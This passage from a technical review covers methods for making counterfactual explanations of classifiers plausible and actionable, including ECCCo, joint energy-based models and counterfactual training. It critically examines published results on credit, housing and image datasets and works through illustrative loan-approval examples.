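$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \epsilon_i} \ell\big(f_\theta(z), y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \epsilon_o} \ell\big(f_\theta(z), \text{uniform}\big)\Big]$$

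The first term is adversarial training on the labelled images. The second trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on unrelated images, each altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible. The network's confidence therefore drops when a counterfactual search moves away from real images.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack could alter each image by a distance of up to 0.5, and both methods that trained on altered versions of the labelled images used a radius of 0.25.

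| Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average confidence on unrelated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial, on labelled images | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, on unrelated images only | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| RATIO | 70.5 | 33.9 |

RATIO cost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. The third row is surprising, because that network resisted about half of the attacks without having trained on altered versions of the labelled images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on unrelated images stops irrelevant features from affecting confidence in general. (That network was also smaller than the others.)

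The RATIO paper reports that confidence in its counterfactuals tends to rise only after features of the target class have appeared, and that RATIO's advantage over plain adversarial training is clearest when the search starts from an unrelated image. The numbers in the table support part of this explanation, but they measure robustness and confidence rather than plausibility. People judge whether a feature has appeared by looking at the images, and the experiments did not include tabular data.

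### Using the model's uncertainty

A search can also use the model's own uncertainty to avoid unrealistic inputs. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, start from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x' \mid y^+) \propto p(y^+ \mid x')\, p(x')$$

The classifier already estimates the first factor, the probability of the desired class. The second, the probability of the input, usually requires a separate generative model. Schut and colleagues instead use epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and tends to be low near the training examples. They estimate it with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions they average. Where training data is sparse, the networks tend to disagree, which makes the averaged prediction less certain. Aleatoric uncertainty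 comes from overlap between classes and is high for ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a four or a nine.

Both kinds of uncertainty are low when the ensemble gives the desired class a probability near 1. The algorithm can therefore raise that probability without measuring uncertainty separately. At each step it changes the most influential feature by a fixed amount, stopping once the averaged probability passes a set level. Schut and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on a score that compares how well models of the target class and the original class can reconstruct the counterfactual.

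High confidence is a good guide only if the model is rarely confident about unrealistic inputs. When Altmeyer and colleagues applied the search method of Schut and colleagues to a single classifier of digits with no protection against such inputs, it turned a nine into something like an adversarial example. Schut and colleagues found that their method produced more realistic counterfactuals when the training data included adversarial examples, which the digit classifier had not been trained on.

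*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the two uncertainties separately. Its search lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start, but lowers aleatoric uncertainty only once the desired class has a probability of at least 0.5. It sums both over a small neighbourhood of the candidate, which should favour counterfactuals that still work after a slight shift. Like the method of Schut and colleagues, it can use only the uncertainty estimates that the trained model provides.

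### Reading a classifier as an energy-based model

Uncertainty is an indirect guide to whether an input is typical. In 2020, Grathwohl and colleagues proposed joint energy-based models, which train a classifier to represent the distribution of its inputs directly. A neural network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits $f_\theta(x)[y]$ into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp f_\theta(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'} \exp f_\theta(x)[y']}$$

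Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not determine the overall level of the logits. A joint energy-based model uses that level to record how common an input is. It defines the energy of an input together with a class as the negative logit, and gives low energies high probability:

$$E_\theta(x, y) = -f_\theta(x)[y], \qquad p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(-E_\theta(x,y)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

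Here $Z(\theta)$ is the total over all possible inputs and classes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the classes gives the energy of the input alone:

$$E_\theta(x) = -\log \sum_{y} \exp f_\theta(x)[y]$$

Suppose the logits for "repays" and "defaults" are 2 and 0 for one applicant and 12 and 10 for another. Both applicants have a repayment probability of 0.88. Their energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, so under the model the second applicant's record is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first's. An ordinary classifier's logits also differ in this way, but its training does not make the difference match the data distribution.

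Joint training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$$

The first part is the usual classification objective. The second is difficult because nobody can compute $Z(\theta)$ for inputs with many features. Its gradient, however, needs only samples from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(\tilde{x})\big]$$

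Each update lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples the model produces. If the model assigns low energy to an unrealistic region, its samples will tend to come from there, and training will raise the region's energy until they no longer do.

The usual sampler is the one that draws the artificial inputs for measuring faithfulness. Called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, it repeats the step

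$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2} \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ is random noise. The samples follow the model's distribution exactly only with infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Training has to make do with short runs, because it needs new samples for every update. A short run may miss a low-energy region altogether, and training then leaves that region uncorrected. The generative part of the loss is also a difference between two energies, with no lower limit, so a poor sampler can let the two drift apart while the loss appears to improve. These problems make training unstable and sensitive to settings such as the step size.

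Joint training provides some robustness. Augustin and colleagues tested a published joint energy-based model on CIFAR-10, and it was 40.5 per cent accurate under the attacks that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. However, its average confidence on unrelated images was 69.7 per cent, higher than the ordinary network's 62.0, although its developers claim that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images. This was a single model, tested by the developers of a competing method, but the result is a reason to check whether generative training has had its intended effect.

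### Searching by energy

ECCCo, the energy-based search of Altmeyer and colleagues, works on any classifier with accessible gradients and does not change the training. For a desired class $y^+$ it solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega\big(C_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first two terms come from the Wachter search. The third is the energy for the desired class, which is again the negative logit. ECCCo does not need the sampler for this because the model's weights stay fixed during the search, so the total that makes the probabilities add up to one is constant.

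The last term uses conformal prediction to penalise uncertainty. Held-out data determine a cut-off for how badly a label may fit an input, and $C_\theta(x')$ is the set of labels that pass. If the set contains both "approve" and "reject", the case is unclear, and $\Omega$ adds a penalty for the extra label. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on single networks and ensembles, with both ordinary and joint energy-based training. The table shows results on the Californian housing data, with the ordinary ensemble before each arrow and the joint energy-based ensemble after it. Lower is better in both columns.

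| Search method | Average distance to real examples of the desired class | Average distance to samples from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 1.13 → 0.99 | 4.04 → 1.71 |
| Schut | 1.15 → 1.10 | 4.00 → 1.59 |
| REVISE | 0.58 → 0.59 | 3.96 → 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 → 0.69 | 3.69 → 1.40 |
| ECCCo+ | 1.20 → 0.60 | 3.88 → 1.28 |

Joint training cut the distance between ECCCo's counterfactuals and real examples by almost two-thirds. REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic with both ensembles because REVISE gets its realism from a separate generative model. The Wachter search improved only slightly, because it still stops soon after crossing the decision boundary. A bank that adopted generative training but kept using the Wachter search would therefore get little of the benefit.

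The second column is less informative about the effect of training, since the samples also change with the model. Altmeyer and colleagues also ran ECCCo with terms removed. On these data, removing the uncertainty penalty hardly changed the results. Removing the energy term made them almost the same as the Wachter search's, so that term accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two methods.

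Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations. The housing results fit that claim, but the results for handwritten digits fit it less well. For the digits, distance measured how much two images differ in structure, so lower scores are better. ECCCo scored 0.420 with a simple network and 0.387 with a convolutional network, which is better suited to images, while the Wachter search scored 0.344 and 0.335. ECCCo+, which restricts the search, did better than Wachter with both networks, at 0.306 and 0.310, so the result depended more on that restriction than on the choice of network. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that ECCCo can overshoot when seeking low energy unless its settings are right.

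### A wider test of joint energy-based models

*Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (Pezzali, 2024), a Delft bachelor's thesis that Altmeyer co-supervised, tested generative training on more datasets. For each of eight combinations of dataset and network, Pezzali trained the network once in the ordinary way and once as a joint energy-based model. He then ran ECCCo without its uncertainty penalty on inputs that both versions classified correctly, and measured the average distance from each counterfactual to the 100 nearest training examples of the target class.

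Among valid counterfactuals, joint training clearly reduced this distance in two of the eight cases and increased it in two others. Both clear improvements were small, from 2.37 to 2.13 on an artificial dataset and from 4.90 to 4.72 with one of two networks for German credit data. The largest change was an increase from 0.33 to 1.91 on an artificial dataset with one class in a ring around the other. On the Californian housing data, the distance fell from 1.62 to 1.43, well within the variation between repeated runs.

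In a second experiment, Pezzali trained each joint energy-based model ten times from different random starting weights. If generative training makes counterfactuals realistic, the runs with the best generative loss should have produced the most plausible ones. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, and most were close to zero.

These results are evidence against the assumption that joint training reliably helps, but weaker evidence about what it can do when it succeeds. One joint energy-based model for handwritten digits was only 22 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent after ordinary training, and only 131 of its 4,140 counterfactuals were valid. Pezzali did not try to stabilise the training and used the same search settings for every dataset. He also used single networks, whereas the large improvement on the housing data came from ensembles. Altmeyer later combined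 generative training and adversarial robustness in one loss that uses counterfactuals during training.

### Training on counterfactuals with the wrong labels

If a counterfactual contains real features of the desired class, another model should be able to learn that class from it. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, tested this on images. They first trained a classifier in the ordinary way, then altered each training image towards a randomly chosen target class $\tilde{y}$ by solving

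$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \gamma\, \ell\big(f(x'), \tilde{y}\big) - \tau\, \hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta \lVert x' - x \rVert_0$$

The term $\hat{q}$ rewards plausibility by estimating how common the altered image would be in the target class, and the last term counts the altered pixels. Sadiku and colleagues then labeled each altered image with its target class. For example, they labeled a picture of a water bird as a land bird if it had been changed just enough for the first classifier to predict "land bird". They trained a second network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

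Because the targets were random, an image's original content did not predict its new label, and only the alteration did. (The paper's formal definition requires every target to differ from the true class. With two classes, a network that learned from the original content would then classify unaltered images wrongly, so success would be even more remarkable.) The second network still classified 86.5 per cent of unaltered bird images correctly, compared with 87.6 per cent for a network trained on the original images and labels. The alterations must therefore have contained features that distinguish real water birds from real land birds.

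This does not distinguish plausible counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because training on adversarial alterations also gave an accuracy of about 86 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019 and argued that adversarial examples use patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the class. If they are right, an unrealistic counterfactual may reflect a real pattern in the data, even though it looks like noise and is useless as advice.

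The difference appeared on images with misleading backgrounds. Most water birds in the training set were on water, and only 56 images showed one on land. On its least accurate type of image, the network trained on plausible counterfactuals was 76.1 per cent accurate, compared with 65.0 per cent after ordinary training and 56.6 to 61.7 per cent after training on adversarial alterations. Training on counterfactuals made without the plausibility term gave 63.0 per cent. Plausible alterations seem to have carried more information about the birds and less about the background.

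Some of that information may have come from the density estimate $\hat{q}$, which uses the data separately from the first classifier, so the gain does not measure only what that classifier had learned. On a second dataset, of large and small dogs, the network trained on plausible counterfactuals had an overall accuracy of 81.8 per cent, compared with 78.1 to 79.4 per cent for the other kinds of alteration and 83.1 per cent for ordinary training.

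## Counterfactual training: the loss and its results on plausibility

The samples used to train a joint energy-based model usually start from random noise, so they may miss the unrealistic inputs that a counterfactual search would reach from a real applicant. Altmeyer and colleagues introduced counterfactual training in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Their method uses the counterfactual search to produce the samples. In each round, the algorithm searches for counterfactuals under the network's current weights. The loss then pushes the network to treat them as less typical of the desired class than real members of that class.

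Counterfactual training aims to produce a network whose faithful and valid counterfactuals are also plausible and actionable. Requiring faithfulness rules out REVISE's approach, which relies on a second model to make counterfactuals plausible.

### The four terms

With $E_\theta(x, y)$ again standing for the energy, the negative logit for class $y$, the loss for one person is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+, y^+) - E_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}}, y^+)\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_{\text{AE}}), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[E_\theta(x^+, y^+)^2 + E_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}}, y^+)^2\big]$$

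The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second compares $x^+$, a real example of the target class $y^+$, with $x'_{\text{CE}}$, a finished counterfactual for that class. Minimising this term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. The third is an adversarial loss on $x'_{\text{AE}}$, an unfinished counterfactual that keeps the person's original label. The last term penalises large energies of either sign, because the energy difference has no lower limit and could otherwise dominate the loss.

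By default, $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.25. Altmeyer and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ separately for each dataset, from 0.01 to 0.5.

The recourse loss of Ross and colleagues raises the approval score of an applicant's altered input. The second term of counterfactual training does nearly the opposite, because it lowers the approval logit of a similar input unless people who actually repaid have much the same features. This stops unrealistic changes from leading to a loan, but nothing in the loss ensures that the applicant can get one through realistic changes within their reach.

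### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws a group of people from the training data: 1,000 for the artificial datasets in the experiments and 5,000 for the others. For each person it picks a random target class, different from the one the network currently predicts, and a random real example of that class.
2. It runs a gradient search for a counterfactual for each person, by default for up to 30 steps. The main experiments use ECCCo, the search that looks for low-energy inputs, without its uncertainty penalty.
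3. If the network's probability for the target class reaches a threshold τ, the search has finished, and the algorithm stores the result as $x'_{\text{CE}}$.
4. From the same search it also stores the last point at which every feature had changed by less than a small limit ε. This is $x'_{\text{AE}}$.
5. It divides the ordinary training data into batches, spreads the stored examples among them and updates the weights on each batch.

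Suppose ε is 0.1 standard deviations, or €800 of debt, and each step of the search lowers the debt of the applicant who owes €20,000 by €300. After two steps she owes €19,400. The third step would bring the total change to €900, which exceeds ε, so the algorithm stores the €19,400 version with her original label, "defaults". The search continues until the network predicts "repays", perhaps at €10,000, and the algorithm stores that version as the finished counterfactual.

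The adversarial examples therefore require almost no extra computation. They are probably milder than those of standard adversarial training, which looks for the worst alteration within the limit, whereas this search also optimizes for low energy. The algorithm identifies them only by their small distance from the original. Freiesleben's definition also requires that the network misclassify them.

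Running the searches for a whole round at once lets many processors share the work. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried searching separately for each batch, which took longer and made no discernible difference to the outcome.

### The energy difference for one pair

Suppose the network's logit for "repays" is 2 for a real repayer and 3 for the finished counterfactual. Their energies are −2 and −3, so the energy difference is −2 − (−3) = 1. The difference is positive because the network scores the counterfactual as a more typical repayer than the real one. The table uses this invented pair with $\lambda_{\text{div}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$, and leaves out the prediction and adversarial terms.

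| | Logit, real repayer | Logit, counterfactual | Energy difference | Sum of squared energies | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 1.80 |
| After an update | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 11.1 | 0.96 |
| Lowest possible total | 2.5 | −2.5 | −5.0 | 12.5 | −1.25 |
| Extreme logits | 20.0 | −20.0 | −40.0 | 800.0 | 60.00 |

Without the squared energies, the last row would have the lowest total, and training would keep pushing the two logits apart. The squared energies put the minimum at logits of $\pm\lambda_{\text{div}}/(2\lambda_{\text{reg}})$, which is ±2.5 here. At the smallest $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ in the experiments, the minimum would be at ±25, so $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ strongly affects how far training can separate the pair.

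If the search returned a counterfactual with exactly the same features as the real repayer, the network would give both the same logit, and the energy difference would be zero whatever the weights. This term therefore has less effect on training as counterfactuals come to resemble real examples.

### Two measures of implausibility

The first measure is the average distance to real examples of the target class, as in the tests of ECCCo:

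$$\text{IP}(x', X^+) = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} \lVert x' - x \rVert_1$$

The distance adds up the absolute differences in all features. It works reasonably well for a class that forms a single compact cluster, but even then it is lowest in the middle of the cluster, so a typical member near the edge counts as less plausible.

This measure of plausibility can be badly wrong for a ring-shaped class. On a ring of radius 1, the empty centre has an average L1 distance of 4/π, or 1.27, to the points of the ring, while the point (1, 0) on the ring has an average of 1 + 2/π, or 1.64. The centre therefore scores as more plausible, even though there are no real examples there. Percentage changes are also hard to interpret, because even a real example does not score zero. Scoring real examples against one another would show how much room for improvement there was.

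Altmeyer and colleagues introduced a second measure that compares the counterfactuals as a group with the target class as a group. It is an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{IP}^* = \overline{k}(X', X') + \overline{k}(X^+, X^+) - 2\,\overline{k}(X', X^+)$$

Here $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bars denote averages over pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 among the counterfactuals, 0.5 among the real examples and 0.4 between the two groups. The discrepancy is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the counterfactuals had the same distribution as the real examples, the three averages would be equal in expectation and the discrepancy would be zero.

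This measure handles the ring correctly, but it also penalises a lack of variety. If every counterfactual were the same realistic repayer, the three averages might be 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a discrepancy of 0.3. Good advice for rejected applicants does not have to cover the full range of repayers, since most applicants would do best to aim for the repayers who resemble them.

Both measures are proxies for realism, which people might judge differently. Altmeyer notes in his dissertation that some of ECCCo's images looked more plausible than their distances suggested. He would have preferred human ratings, but the experiments produced several million counterfactuals.

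### Results on nine datasets

Four of the datasets are artificial, with two features and two classes: well-separated clusters, overlapping clusters, one ring inside another (Circles) and two interlocking crescents (Moons). Four are tabular: Adult, the California housing data, a set of credit-card customers labelled by whether they defaulted (Cred), and Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), which records whether borrowers ran into financial distress. The last is MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units twice on each dataset, once in the ordinary way and once with counterfactual training.

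They then ran ECCCo on test data with five strengths of its energy penalty and averaged the results over 100 bootstrap rounds. They called a difference significant if its 99 per cent interval excluded zero. Each round draws a new sample of test cases but uses the same trained networks, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would change if training started from different random weights. The choice of starting weights mattered a great deal in Pezzali's tests of joint energy-based models.

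The table gives the baseline's average distance before each arrow and that of the network with counterfactual training after it. Negative percentages are improvements.

| Dataset | Average distance to the target class (IP) | Change in IP | Change in discrepancy (IP*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated clusters | 3.40 → 2.51 | −26% | −51% |
| Circles | 2.36 → 0.97 | −59% | −94% |
| Moons | 1.71 → 1.37 | −20% | −8% (not significant) |
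| Overlapping clusters | 4.44 → 4.52 | +2% (not significant) | +28% (not significant) |
| Adult | 15.16 → 15.13 | −0.2% (not significant) | −34% |
| Californian housing | 7.52 → 6.72 | −11% | −63% |
| Cred | 22.02 → 19.79 | −10% | −50% |
| GMSC | 8.10 → 7.24 | −11% | −25% |
| MNIST | 278.84 → 261.05 | −6% | +70% (not significant) |

The results on tabular data matter most for decisions about people. Average distance fell by about a tenth on three of the four tabular datasets and barely changed on Adult, while the discrepancy fell on all four. The failure on the overlapping clusters also matters because people who repay loans and people who default often have similar records. In separate tests on those clusters, few searches finished when τ was high, which left little data for the energy term.

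Adult raises a similar difficulty. Many of its features are categories, such as type of employer, and Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that this kept the search from producing many valid counterfactuals during training.

The paper's introduction reports that implausibility fell "by up to 90%". That figure depends on a 94 per cent fall in the discrepancy for Circles, where the averages for both networks round to 0.0. A percentage fall from such a small value means little. The small value also seems inconsistent with the first measure, average distance, on which the baseline's counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the target class as the other network's. However, average distance is least reliable for Circles because its classes are ring-shaped. The mean reduction in average distance is 15.6 per cent over all nine datasets and 10.2 per cent without Circles.

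On MNIST, the estimated change in the discrepancy is too noisy to support a conclusion, with a standard error of 218 percentage points. However, the published images show recognisable digits after counterfactual training, while the baseline's digits are hard to read.

### Validity and cost

Those averages cover only valid counterfactuals, and on several datasets the search found fewer of them after counterfactual training. The next table shows how often the search succeeded when every feature could vary, and how the average distance from the original input changed.

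| Dataset | Share of counterfactuals that are valid | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separated clusters | 1.00 → 1.00 | +27% |
| Circles | 0.51 → 1.00 | −40% |
| Moons | 1.00 → 1.00 | −33% |
| Overlapping clusters | 0.98 → 0.86 | −12% |
| Adult | 0.99 → 0.68 | +5% (not significant) |
| Californian housing | 1.00 → 1.00 | +33% |
| Cred | 1.00 → 0.72 | −27% |
| GMSC | 1.00 → 0.94 | +22% |
| MNIST | 1.00 → 1.00 | +41% |
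| Average | 0.94 → 0.91 | +1.7% |

On Adult and Cred, about three searches in ten now return nothing an applicant could use. This also weakens the plausibility results for those datasets. The Cred averages leave out 28 per cent of the searches under the new network and almost none under the baseline. If the failed searches are the ones that start farthest from the target class, the average distance can drop without any individual counterfactual becoming more realistic. The same selection could account for some of the drop in cost on Cred. Comparing the networks only on people for whom both have a valid counterfactual would remove this problem.

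Altmeyer and colleagues expected validity to fall, because the method deliberately removes easily reached, unrealistic counterfactuals. They give three reasons not to regard this as a fault. First, the search was limited to 50 steps, and a longer one would succeed more often. Second, people care about how much they have to change, which fell on most datasets, and not about how many steps a computer's search takes. Third, a valid counterfactual that requires an enormous change is of little practical use.

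The first reply is reasonable, but an experiment with longer searches is needed to show how much validity would recover. The second does not match the results in the table, where cost significantly fell on four datasets and rose on four others. It fits the separate tests with immutable features better. The third is true of very costly counterfactuals, but when a search runs out of steps, an applicant cannot tell whether the missing counterfactual was costly, slow to find or non-existent, and would want to know.

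It is still surprising that the required changes became smaller on any dataset, since a realistic counterfactual normally lies farther from the original than the nearest valid one. The likely reason is that the search method, ECCCo, looks for low-energy points, which under a conventionally trained network can be far from the original without being close to real examples. Counterfactual training can then make counterfactuals both closer to the original and more realistic, as it did on Circles and Moons. On the housing data and GMSC, the more realistic counterfactuals required larger changes.

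### Whether the network has learned better explanations

The main comparison uses ECCCo both to train the network and to test it. Training raises the energy of the inputs that ECCCo tends to return, so the test favours the method, much as the one-step search favoured the recourse loss of Ross and colleagues. The choice makes sense because the aim is to improve faithful counterfactuals, which ECCCo was designed to find. But a bank may use another search, such as Wachter's, whose counterfactuals improved little with joint energy-based training and might improve little here too.

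Altmeyer and colleagues varied the search used in training. ECCCo generally gave the best results, followed by the Wachter search. REVISE gave the worst, often making counterfactuals less plausible than the baseline's. REVISE seldom finds the unrealistic inputs that the classifier accepts, so training has little opportunity to correct those errors. This supports the idea that counterfactual training works by exposing the network's own errors. However, all these tests used ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals for evaluation.

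Part of the improvement may also come from the trained model being less confident. By default, the search in the evaluation stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.95, which with two classes requires a gap of about 2.9 between the logits. Suppose two linear models have the same decision boundary, and the search can change only debt. If each standard deviation of debt shifts the gap by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second, the search stops about 1.5 standard deviations past the boundary in the first and 2.9 in the second. The two models classify everyone identically, but the second model's counterfactuals lie deeper in the target class, where they will often look more plausible.

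Two terms of the loss could have this effect, since the penalty on squared energies keeps logits small and adversarial training discourages large weights. Smaller weights also mean smaller gradients, so more searches would run out of steps. The results on GMSC, with better plausibility, higher cost and slightly lower validity, are consistent with this explanation, but it does not account for Circles or Moons, where cost fell. In earlier work described in his dissertation, Altmeyer found that requiring a higher probability before the search stops is a simple way to get counterfactuals deeper inside the target class. A useful control would be to scale down the baseline's logits until both networks were equally confident, then repeat the comparison.

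### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy on unaltered test data changed little on most datasets, but it dropped substantially on GMSC. In the tuning experiments on artificial data, accuracy fell on average by at most about one percentage point, for example from 0.92 to 0.91 on the overlapping clusters.

Altmeyer and colleagues also tested the networks on inputs altered by a one-step attack and a stronger 40-step attack, with perturbations of up to 0.1. On some datasets, the strongest alterations reduced the baseline's accuracy to almost zero, while the networks with counterfactual training kept much of theirs. This is a clear gain, although the adversarial term directly trains for this robustness.

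On GMSC the baseline's accuracy fell especially fast under attack. Altmeyer and colleagues infer that meaningless associations had inflated its higher accuracy on unaltered data. That is possible, but the associations helped it classify borrowers it had not seen in training, so they carried information about who would get into difficulty. A lender might give up such patterns for better explanations, but it would lose some accuracy. Altmeyer's dissertation therefore goes too far in concluding that the benefits "do not come at the cost of reduced predictive performance".

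### The contribution of each term

A network trained with ordinary loss alone is a weak baseline. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that changing only the training shows its effect most clearly, and that they do not claim to beat the best methods for robustness or generative modelling. They also removed each of the two main terms in turn. The version without the energy difference is a form of adversarial training, and the version without the adversarial term resembles a joint energy-based model.

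Each version improved plausibility and robustness on its own. When both terms were present, the energy difference affected plausibility more, perhaps because its weight is twice as large. Adding the adversarial term helped noticeably on Adult and MNIST. Adult had produced few finished counterfactuals, and the adversarial term also lets the model learn from searches that never finish.

On the two credit datasets, Cred and GMSC, the full loss gave the most robust networks but no better plausibility than the simpler versions. A lender interested only in plausibility might therefore do as well with one term of the loss as with both.

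The ablation does not settle whether counterfactuals are better negative samples than the ones joint energy-based models normally use, because both reduced versions still get their examples from the counterfactual search. A direct test would keep the energy term and the network the same and replace only the search with the usual noisy sampler. It would also measure the difference in training time. Altmeyer and colleagues expect their method to train faster because a search can stop as soon as it reaches the threshold.

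### Settings and training time

Results depended strongly on the settings, most of all on $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$. When it was too low on the artificial datasets, training often produced less plausible and more costly counterfactuals. The best value ranged from 0.01 on MNIST and the separated clusters to 0.5 on Circles and GMSC. The weights on the energy difference and the adversarial term mattered much less.

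Allowing more search steps and generating more counterfactuals in each round generally helped, because both give the energy term more finished examples. A threshold τ of 0.5 worked best on seven of the nine datasets for the same reason. On Moons, where most searches finished anyway, 0.9 was better. A developer applying the method to new data will therefore probably need to tune τ, and it would help to check how many searches finish during training.

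The largest set of tuning runs covered 270 combinations of settings for each artificial dataset. On 34 processors, training took from 49 minutes for Moons to almost four hours for the overlapping clusters. With 100 processors available, a convolutional network on MNIST took about 15 minutes to train ordinarily and 30 to 45 minutes with counterfactual training. The search needs more computation as the number of input features grows, and Altmeyer warns that this may become prohibitive for large inputs.

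Developers may be able to avoid some of this extra computation, because networks tested on the artificial datasets still improved when only the second half of training used counterfactuals. This suggests that a bank could adapt its existing classifier instead of training a new one, though it would need to confirm the result on real credit data. The software is public but still a research tool. *Teaching Opaque Machine Learning Models Plausible and Actionable Explanations* (2026), the abstract for Altmeyer's August talk at JuliaCon, describes the package as fully functional, with room for improvement in its interface, documentation and speed.

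## Reducing reliance on features people cannot change

A classifier can offer everyone recourse and still demand much more of some people than of others. Someone with an unfavourable value on an immutable feature has to make up for it with the features she can change. Suppose a lender knows one immutable and one mutable feature of each applicant. People who default average −0.5 on the immutable feature and −1 on the mutable one, and people who repay average 0.5 and 1. The two classes are equally large, and within each class both features have a variance of 1 and no correlation. The most accurate rule approves an applicant when

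$$1 \times \text{immutable} + 2 \times \text{mutable} \geq 0$$

The weights match the gaps between the class averages, 1 and 2. The table compares this rule with two that rely less on the immutable feature. The last three columns show how far an applicant at −1 on the mutable feature (the average defaulter is at −0.5) would have to raise it, depending on her immutable value.

| Weights (immutable, mutable) | Accuracy | Change needed at −0.5 | Change needed at −2 | Change needed at 1 |
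|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 86.8% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 2 | 86.2% | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 2 | 84.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ignoring the immutable feature lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. It halves the change needed by someone whose value for it is −2, but doubles the change needed by someone whose value is 1, because that person loses an advantage. Halving the feature's weight instead produces half of each effect and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, because accuracy changes slowly near the best weights.

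Limits on the features make the difference greater. If nobody can raise the mutable feature above 1, the most accurate rule can never approve anyone below −2 on the immutable feature. Halving the immutable feature's weight lowers that cutoff to −4, and a weight of zero removes it. Ustun and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can deny recourse in this way. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends the result to models that predict from labelled examples in their input, without further training.

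### Protecting a feature in counterfactual training

The counterfactual training of Altmeyer and colleagues includes a way to reduce a model's reliance on chosen features. The search for counterfactuals is subject to the same limits during training as it will be afterwards, so it leaves an immutable feature such as age unchanged. By itself, this would make training penalise a young loan applicant's counterfactual for differing in age from most real people who repaid, even though no permitted change could close that gap. The penalty would come from the energy difference, the part of the loss that makes real examples of the target class more typical than counterfactuals.

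In a linear model, the gradient of the energy difference for feature $d$'s weight in the target class's logit is

$$x'_d - x^+_d$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual and $x^+$ the real example. To protect a feature, the algorithm copies the counterfactual's value into the real example, which makes this gradient zero. It does the same when a feature can move in only one direction and the real example lies in the other. If education can only rise, for instance, the algorithm copies the value whenever the real example has less education than the counterfactual.

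In the worked example, the search moves the average defaulter from (−0.5, −1) to (−0.5, 0.25), just on the boundary. If the real repayer is at (0.5, 1), the gradients are −1 and −0.75. The next table shows one update that uses only the energy difference, with its default weight of 0.5 and an unrealistically large step size of 1.

| | Weights (immutable, mutable) | Change needed at −2 |
|---|---|---|
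| Before the update | 1, 2 | 2.00 |
| After an update without protection | 1.5, 2.375 | 2.26 |
| After an update with the immutable feature protected | 1, 2.375 | 1.84 |

Training for plausibility without protection makes the model rely more on the immutable feature. With protection, the weight on that feature doesn't change, but the feature matters less because the weight on the other feature grows.

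### What the proof establishes

Altmeyer and colleagues state a general version of this result as Proposition 3.1. It has three premises:

- The classifier is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features.
- Within each class the features follow normal distributions without correlation, and their variances are the same in every class.
- At least one other feature is mutable and helps to distinguish the classes.

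The conclusion is that protecting an immutable feature from the energy difference makes the classifier less sensitive to it relative to the other features.

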